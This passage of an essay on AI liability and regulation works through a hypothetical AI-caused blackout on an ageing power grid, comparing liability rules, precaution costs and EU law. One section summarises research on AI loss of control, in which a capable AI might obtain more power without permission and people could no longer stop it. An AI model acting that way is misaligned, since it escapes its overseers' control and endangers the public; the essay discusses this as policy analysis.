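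A developer that was merely careless would therefore owe nothing for a large enough disaster. Customers would bear the loss due to fragility unless they could recover it from the deployer, the utility or the state. A weak network could even help the developer, because if old equipment turned a local outage into a critical harm, the developer would go from ordinary liability for negligence to no liability.

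Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project saw no reason to reduce the liability of existing AI companies, and said that 90% of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting them (WIRED, quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill*, 2026). A poll can't establish that a rule is fair. A stronger objection is that the exemption would leave innocent victims uncompensated when their losses were greatest.

Supporters could reply that the shield would encourage openness. Ramakrishnan, who wants developers to remain liable for negligence, agrees that the threat of lawsuits can discourage them from investigating their own risks, because evidence that a company knew about a danger helps the people suing it. But states can require safety reports without giving anything in return. Illinois has done so with a different law, SB 315, which closely follows California's and New York's laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's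 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that SB 315 also requires independent audits.

SB 3444 had made little progress by the spring. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, a state senator introduced it on 4 February 2026, and it reached the committee on AI and social media two weeks later, with a deadline eventually set for 24 April. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought it was unlikely to pass.

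### Liability for what nobody intended

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In December 2026, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

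The customers in the blackout would be third parties, and presumably nobody intended the AI to overload the lines, so the developer would be the first to owe them money. Who finally bore the cost of the fragility would depend on whether the developer could reduce its payment, or recover part of it, because of the utility's neglect.

The word "unintended" could be hard to apply when the power network is weak. Suppose the utility tells the AI to deliver as much power as possible on a hot day, and the old lines fail when it does. The developer could argue that the AI did what it was supposed to do and that only the result was unintended.

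One argument for the rule is that it is often easier to show that an AI did something its developer didn't want than to find the careless decision behind it. Ramakrishnan's malfunction proposal relies on a similar idea, and one version depends on whether the model acted against the developer's specific intentions. A legislature could reduce the ambiguity by asking whether the AI exceeded a limit that its developer had set or should have set. For the grid, such limits might include the safe load on an old line.

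### When the damage exceeds what any firm can pay

No liability rule can make a bankrupt company pay in full. To show how large a disaster could be, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. A company that could never pay such sums has less financial reason to prevent the largest disasters.

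Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability makes this problem worse. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller one. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful.

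Friedman proposes that the other frontier AI companies pay whatever the responsible company can't. The proposal is based on the state guaranty associations that pay claims when an insurer fails. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which regulators might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

In the blackout that is a hundred times larger, the combination of the AI fault and the ageing causes $7 billion of the loss. Leave aside the deployer and the state, and suppose that a jury would assign 40% of the responsibility to a careless developer and 60% to the utility. If the utility is bankrupt and the developer can pay only $5 billion, the rules divide the $7 billion as follows:

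| Rule | Developer | Other AI companies | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, several liability | 2.8 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Negligence, joint and several liability | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| The model bill, with one developer in the chain | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| SB 3444, if the developer qualifies | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Joint and several liability, plus shared residual liability | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Shared residual liability compensates the customers in full only because another rule already makes the developer liable for the whole amount. It would add nothing under SB 3444, because there would be no unpaid liability to share.

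A possible objection is that companies may take more risks if others will pay for the consequences, a problem known as moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company spend all its own money first. Companies already avoid paying for damage they can't afford, and victims bear the loss. If other AI companies had to pay instead, they would have a reason to monitor one another and share safety technology.

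That answer is less convincing when weak infrastructure makes the damage worse. AI companies can inspect each other's testing, but they have little power to make a utility replace its transformers. The suggested formula also measures a company's size more directly than how careful it is, so a large, careful company could owe more than a small, reckless one. Even the whole industry might be unable to pay for a disaster on the scale of the pandemic.

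A government could require utilities to join the pool and base their contributions on the age of their equipment. Regulated utilities usually recover their costs through their prices, so customers would pay much of this contribution through their bills. They would at least pay it in small amounts before a disaster, with the highest charges on the weakest networks.

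## Should regulation target the AI or the weakness?

Liability rules mostly decide who pays after a disaster. A regulator can act earlier by requiring the developer to prevent the AI fault or the utility to harden its old network. To choose between these measures, the regulator needs to know what each one costs and how much loss it would leave, and dividing the blame doesn't provide that information.

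### What each repair costs

Suppose preventing the AI fault costs 30, and hardening the network so that it performs like a sound one costs 15, again in millions of dollars. If the bad day is certain to come, the totals are:

| Measures taken | Cost of measures | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| AI fix only | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Hardening only | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Both | 45 | 0 | 45 |

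Hardening alone is the best choice. Doing both would prevent the whole loss, but the regulator would spend 30 to save the last 10.

With the two prices reversed, the AI fix costs 15 and hardening costs 30. The AI fix alone now gives a total of 35, hardening alone gives 40, and both still give 45, so the best choice is the AI fix alone. The Shapley shares are 45 for the fault and 55 for the ageing in both cases, because they depend only on the losses. A regulator that always targeted the larger share would therefore choose hardening in both cases, which is the wrong choice when the prices are reversed.

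The loss of 70 that needed both causes made the blame impossible to divide, but it doesn't affect the choice between the two measures, because either one prevents all of it. Hardening the network leaves a loss of 10 and fixing the AI leaves 20, so hardening is the better single measure unless it costs over 10 more than the AI fix. The interaction does reduce the value of adding a second measure, since the AI fix saves 80 on the ageing network but only 10 on a hardened one.

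### Precautions on both sides

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase objected to asking only how to restrain whoever does the damage. He pointed out that stopping a factory's smoke protects the neighbours but harms the factory, so someone has to compare the two harms. In his main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Three cattle destroy $6 worth of crops a year, four destroy $10 worth, and a fence costs $9, so building the fence is cheaper than accepting the damage with four cattle but not with three. Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two neighbours would reach the best result whoever was liable.

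The same could happen on the network. If the developer had to pay for every loss, it would spend 30 on the AI fix and pay for the remaining 20. If the utility hardened the network instead, the developer would owe only 10, so it would gain by paying the utility anything less than 40 to do the work. The utility would accept anything above 15.

Coase stressed that real bargains are often expensive, because people have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. A developer whose model runs on hundreds of networks may not know which ones are old, and millions of customers can't negotiate with either company. When bargaining is too expensive, the legal rule affects which precautions people take. Coase described direct regulation as one alternative to bargaining.

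The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of the "cheapest cost avoider". *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposes placing liability on the party best able to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result, so that a court doesn't have to do the whole calculation itself.

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, warns that the related idea of a "least-cost avoider" assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. On the network, neither measure prevents the whole loss, so the cheaper one isn't always better. If the AI fix cost 15 and hardening cost 20, hardening would still give the lower total of cost and remaining loss, 30 instead of 35.

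Shavell's own model allows for precautions of any size on both sides. Let *x* be what the injurer spends on care, *y* what the victim spends, *h* the harm from an accident and *p*(*x*, *y*) its probability, which falls as either party spends more. The aim is to minimise

*x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*h*.

If the injurer always pays for the harm, the victim has no financial reason to spend anything on care, so *y* is zero. A defence of contributory negligence restores that reason by denying compensation to careless victims.

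### Three liability rules on the network

We can test different rules by asking what each party would do to keep its own costs down. Assume that both know all the figures, that both can pay, and that they can't bargain. Any loss that the developer doesn't pay falls on the operator, which is the utility. The three rules are:

- The developer pays for every loss, including the 20 that the old equipment would have caused anyway.
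- Each party pays its Shapley share of the loss.
- The developer pays for every loss unless the operator was negligent, in which case the operator bears it all. The operator is negligent if it didn't harden the network when hardening was part of the cheapest solution.

The table gives the total cost under each rule for three pairs of prices:

| Price of AI fix, price of hardening | Lowest possible total | Developer pays everything | Shapley shares | Developer pays unless operator negligent |
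|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 15 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 15, 30 | 35 | 35 | 35 or 40 | 35 |
| 60, 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 | 70 |

When the developer pays for everything, the operator loses its reason to act. At the original prices, the operator could spend 15 and save a great deal, but all the savings would go to the developer. The developer therefore buys the more expensive AI fix, and the total cost is twice what it needed to be.

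A narrower version would charge the developer only for the 80 that its fault added, as the thin-skull rule does. The operator would bear the other 20, so it would spend 15 to harden the network. But if hardening cost 25, the operator would rather bear the 20, even though hardening alone would still be the cheapest solution overall.

The Shapley rule works at the original prices because hardening saves the operator money whatever the developer does. When the prices are reversed, each party would rather wait for the other to act. If the developer buys the AI fix for 15, the operator accepts a loss of 20 instead of spending 30. If the operator hardens first, the developer accepts a loss of 10 instead of spending 15. Both outcomes are stable, but the second costs 5 more in total.

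The Shapley rule fails completely when each measure costs 60. The developer would rather pay its share of 45 and the operator its share of 55, so neither acts and together they lose 100. Each party would have to pay the full price of its precaution but would receive only part of the benefit. Economists call this a "team production problem", and *Reforming Torts and Reducing Accidents* (Friedman, 2018) applies the term to accidents whose likelihood depends on several parties.

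No set of shares that adds up to 100 can solve this problem, because removing the fault saves 80 and removing the ageing saves 90. The rule would have to charge the parties more in total than the blackout cost for each to bear the full effect of its choice. Shavell describes one way to do this, in which injurers pay the state for the harm and victims still bear their own losses. At least one party would then act, but the victims would receive nothing.

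The third rule gives the lowest total in every row, but the court needs good information. Shavell notes that every rule that works requires courts to know the best level of care for at least one party. If the court wrongly excused the operator at the original prices, the total would rise back to 50.

The rule also works only if the operator responds to the threat of liability. A bankrupt or legally protected utility might leave the network as it was. Because the operator was negligent, the developer would then owe nothing and have no reason to fix the AI, and the full loss of 100 would occur.

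AI systems often involve more than two parties, which makes such gaps more likely. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human supervisor who approves an AI's last step is exposed to liability, but the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not.

Holding the developer liable might also change less than lawmakers expect. In one version of the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an AI provider passes its liability on to its business customers through higher fees, and safety investment stays the same. Utilities would have a reason to harden ageing networks if the developer charged more to supply them, but not if it charged a uniform fee.

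### Uncertain faults and slow repairs

The example assumed that the AI would certainly fail. Suppose instead that it fails with probability *q*, while the old equipment causes its loss of 20 either way. Doing nothing costs 20 + 80*q* on average. At the original prices, hardening costs 15 + 10*q* and is the best choice for any value of *q*, because it spends 15 to prevent a loss of 20 even if the AI never fails. At the reversed prices, the best choice depends on *q*:

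| Chance of an AI fault | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 14% | Neither measure |
| From about 14% to 50% | Hardening |
| Above 50% | AI fix |

Two officials could therefore agree on every price and every loss but still choose different targets because they disagreed about how often the AI fails. If the system were new, neither would have much evidence about its failure rate.

The best choice also depends on the number of networks, because a developer can correct a model once for everyone, but each network needs its own hardening. For ten identical ageing networks at the original prices, with an AI that is certain to fail, the AI fix alone gives a total of 30 + 200 = 230. Hardening all ten networks gives 150 + 100 = 250, and doing both gives 180. Doing both is best whenever there are more than three networks.

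Those figures may understate the value of fixing the AI. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that institutions that depend on the same model may all fail together. Repair crews and spare transformers that could restore one power network might not be enough to restore ten at once.

Hardening, however, also protects against threats unrelated to AI. The AI fix was better by 5 at the reversed prices, but if hardening also prevented a loss of 12 from ice storms, hardening would be better by 7. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adds that authorities might need to restrict or shut down infrastructure to contain a dangerous AI system, and that this would do less harm in a society prepared for it.

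Hardening one system may achieve little if another remains weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still delayed because airline employees couldn't get to work by road or rail.

Infrastructure also takes a long time to repair. Suppose hardening takes five years and a bad day comes once a year. An AI fix that is ready immediately would save 80 a year until the hardening is finished, so it would pay for itself in the first year even if it cost 30. After that it would save only 10 a year. A regulator might therefore order the AI fix first, even when hardening would be the better choice if both were available today.

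### Weakness that grows with the AI

Using AI can create new weaknesses, so the AI and the weakness are not always separate. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, trace many of AI's environmental risks to its integration into infrastructure and to path dependence, in which earlier choices become hard to reverse. Similarly, after ten years of AI control of a power grid, the utility may no longer employ anyone who can run the network by hand. If a fault on a hardened network then caused a loss of 40 instead of 10, the total would be 55 with hardening alone, 50 with the AI fix alone and 45 with both.

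Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research describe a more extreme version of this process. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a highly capable AI has enough resources, access and authority to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. Loss of control broadly means that people can no longer direct or stop the AI effectively. They compare the vulnerability to a powder keg and the "catalyst" that sets it off to a spark. The catalyst could be misalignment, in which the AI's goals differ from what people intended, or an ordinary malfunction.

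As in the blackout, the disaster needs both conditions. But the vulnerability in this account is mainly the power an AI has, rather than worn equipment. Stix and colleagues think people will keep giving AI more power because doing so is profitable and gives countries a strategic advantage. A sufficiently advanced AI might also obtain more power without permission.

They advise considering where an AI operates, what tools it has and what it may do with them, and limiting its permissions to the minimum its task requires. This suggests a third target for regulation, the connection between the AI and the infrastructure. Suppose the utility stopped the AI from sending heavy loads through old lines, losing 5 in efficiency. If this prevented the 70 in losses that occur only when both causes are present, 30 would remain, for a total of 35 including the lost efficiency. Hardening would still be better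 at the original prices, but the utility could impose the limit much sooner.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) also argues for limits on AI in critical infrastructure. Designers usually prepare autonomous systems for uncertainty they can represent statistically, but a crisis can bring events that no model included. Those events still require human judgement, so the utility would have to keep trained staff even if the AI performed better on ordinary days.

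Stix and colleagues are less convincing when they predict that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control. They reason that nobody can guarantee that an AI will never malfunction. But a risk above zero can still be tiny. A yearly chance of 1 in a million, for example, gives a risk of only 0.01% over a century. They don't estimate the probability, and counting possible paths can't replace an estimate. Their argument supports building safeguards that still work after a malfunction more than it supports expecting a disaster.

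### A survey of responsibility and vulnerability

A group can be highly exposed to a risk without being the right one to regulate. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the group's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. They considered 24 risks and rated seven kinds of actor separately on responsibility and vulnerability, using scales from 1 to 5:

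| Actor | Typical responsibility | Typical vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 | 3–4 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 | – |
| Members of the public and others affected | 2–3 | 4–5 |

The figures are the usual range of medians across the risks. The experts also rated AI users among the most vulnerable. They rated "infrastructure providers" the least vulnerable, but the survey used this term for suppliers of computing power, cloud services and data, not power companies, so the ratings don't suggest that electricity grids are safe.

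The responsibility ratings are also hard to translate into regulation because Saeri and colleagues combined an actor's obligation to act, its ability to act and its causal influence into one score. These three factors can differ a great deal. For example, a utility might be the only party able to replace a transformer but have no duty to do so.

On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as one with over a million deaths. Their estimate fell to about 12% if governments and organisations made "pragmatic mitigations". But the survey didn't specify the mitigations or ask which ones would work or what they would cost. A regulator could use the results to decide whom to question first, but would need other evidence to choose between fixing the AI and strengthening the grid. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who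 volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

### European duties on developers and operators

The European Union already regulates both sides, mostly through separate laws:

| Law | Who has duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act (rules for the most capable general-purpose models) | Model developers | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents |
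| NIS2 Directive | Operators in sectors such as energy, transport and health | Manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Operators that governments identify as critical | Prepare for natural hazards, accidents and sabotage, and recover from them |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Manage and test digital systems, and control risks from technology suppliers |

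In the blackout, the worn transformers would fall mainly under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, and the security of the utility's control systems would fall under NIS2. If an AI agent disrupted a bank's payments, DORA would apply. All three laws apply whether or not AI started the trouble, but their duties are general, and none sets a maximum age for a transformer.

The developer's duties under the AI Act apply wherever people use its model, but they focus on certain large-scale risks. These include loss of control, which the EU's code of practice for developers lists as a systemic risk, according to Stix and colleagues. A simple mistake in controlling a power line might not count as a systemic risk. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, including AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports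 that the EU has revised the Act's timelines.

Supervising a few developers is easier than supervising thousands of operators. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. By contrast, *Denmark Misses a Security Deadline* (Teige, 2026) reports that Denmark was still identifying the operators covered by the Critical Entities Resilience Directive almost four months after the 17 July deadline for governments to do so. Once identified, an operator still has to assess its risks and do the work of strengthening its network.

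Some weaknesses are also in software that operators buy from other companies. In early December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. A bank can install a patch quickly, but it usually can't write one for another company's software. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead places duties on the makers of digital products. Its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, according to *CRA Reporting and NIS2* (Ampyx Cyber, 2026).

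### Why regulate both?

Regulating developers makes most sense when many networks use the same model, when developers can fix the AI quickly, or when operators can't afford repairs. A poor country may be unable to rebuild its grid within ten years, but it could still benefit from a safer model. Regulating operators makes most sense when many different threats could exploit the same weakness, or when nobody can predict how the AI will fail.

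Without regulation, both sides would probably do too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create. It also says that the benefits of resilience spread widely, so each organisation has too little reason to pay for it. For instance, if the utility paid for stronger lines, some of the benefit would go to shops and hospitals that didn't help pay for them.

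Another reason to regulate both is that either measure may fail. Suppose hardening costs 15 and the AI fix costs 12. If they always work, spending plus losses total 25 with hardening alone and 27 with both, so the AI fix isn't worth buying. Now suppose each has an independent 10% chance of failing. Hardening alone leaves an average loss of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19, for a total of 34. With both measures, the average loss is 3.7 and the total is 30.7, so buying both is better.

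This reasoning doesn't justify every extra safeguard. At the original price of 30 for the AI fix, doing both would still cost more than hardening alone. The two measures might also fail for the same reason, perhaps because one contractor tested both, in which case the second would add less protection.

There is also little evidence about which resilience measures work against AI risks, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges. Even the aim can be unclear. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a tension between preserving an existing system and transforming it. A utility could satisfy the first aim by replacing its old transformers with identical new ones, but the second might require a different kind of grid. Regulators should probably require tests of how a network performs during a simulated AI failure, not just count the money spent on it.

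Such tests would need information from both companies, because the utility knows which lines are weak and the developer knows more about how its model might fail. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that coordination among regulators, infrastructure operators and AI companies becomes critical during a crisis. If separate agencies supervised the developer and the utility, each could approve the company it supervised without anyone testing the combination that causes the loss of 70.

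### Does stressing fragility excuse developers?

A developer could cite the precaution figures in its own defence, arguing that the blackout is the utility's responsibility if hardening the grid is the cheapest way to prevent it. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues objected to assigning responsibility to affected people because this "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". The same concern applies to holding a small town responsible for an old grid that it can't afford to replace.

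The party best placed to act may not be the one that should pay. A government could order the utility to harden its network and charge a careless developer the 15, and the total cost would still be 25. The developer would still need to make its model safe for networks that nobody had hardened yet.

This reply doesn't work if the law lets the operator's neglect cancel the developer's liability, as the third rule does. The developer would then have a real excuse, and customers could be left with the loss. Nguyen and colleagues found that mock jurors often moved an AI's share of the fault onto victims and users, and they propose joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and cause an indivisible harm. They accept that this could be expensive for smaller AI companies and might slow innovation.

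Emphasizing the AI's role can excuse operators in the same way. When officials blamed AI for the outages of November 2026, they drew attention away from a badly installed router and from software that nobody had tested under enough load. A regulator can avoid both excuses by ordering the cheapest repair and stating in the order that it doesn't reduce what either company owes the people it harms.
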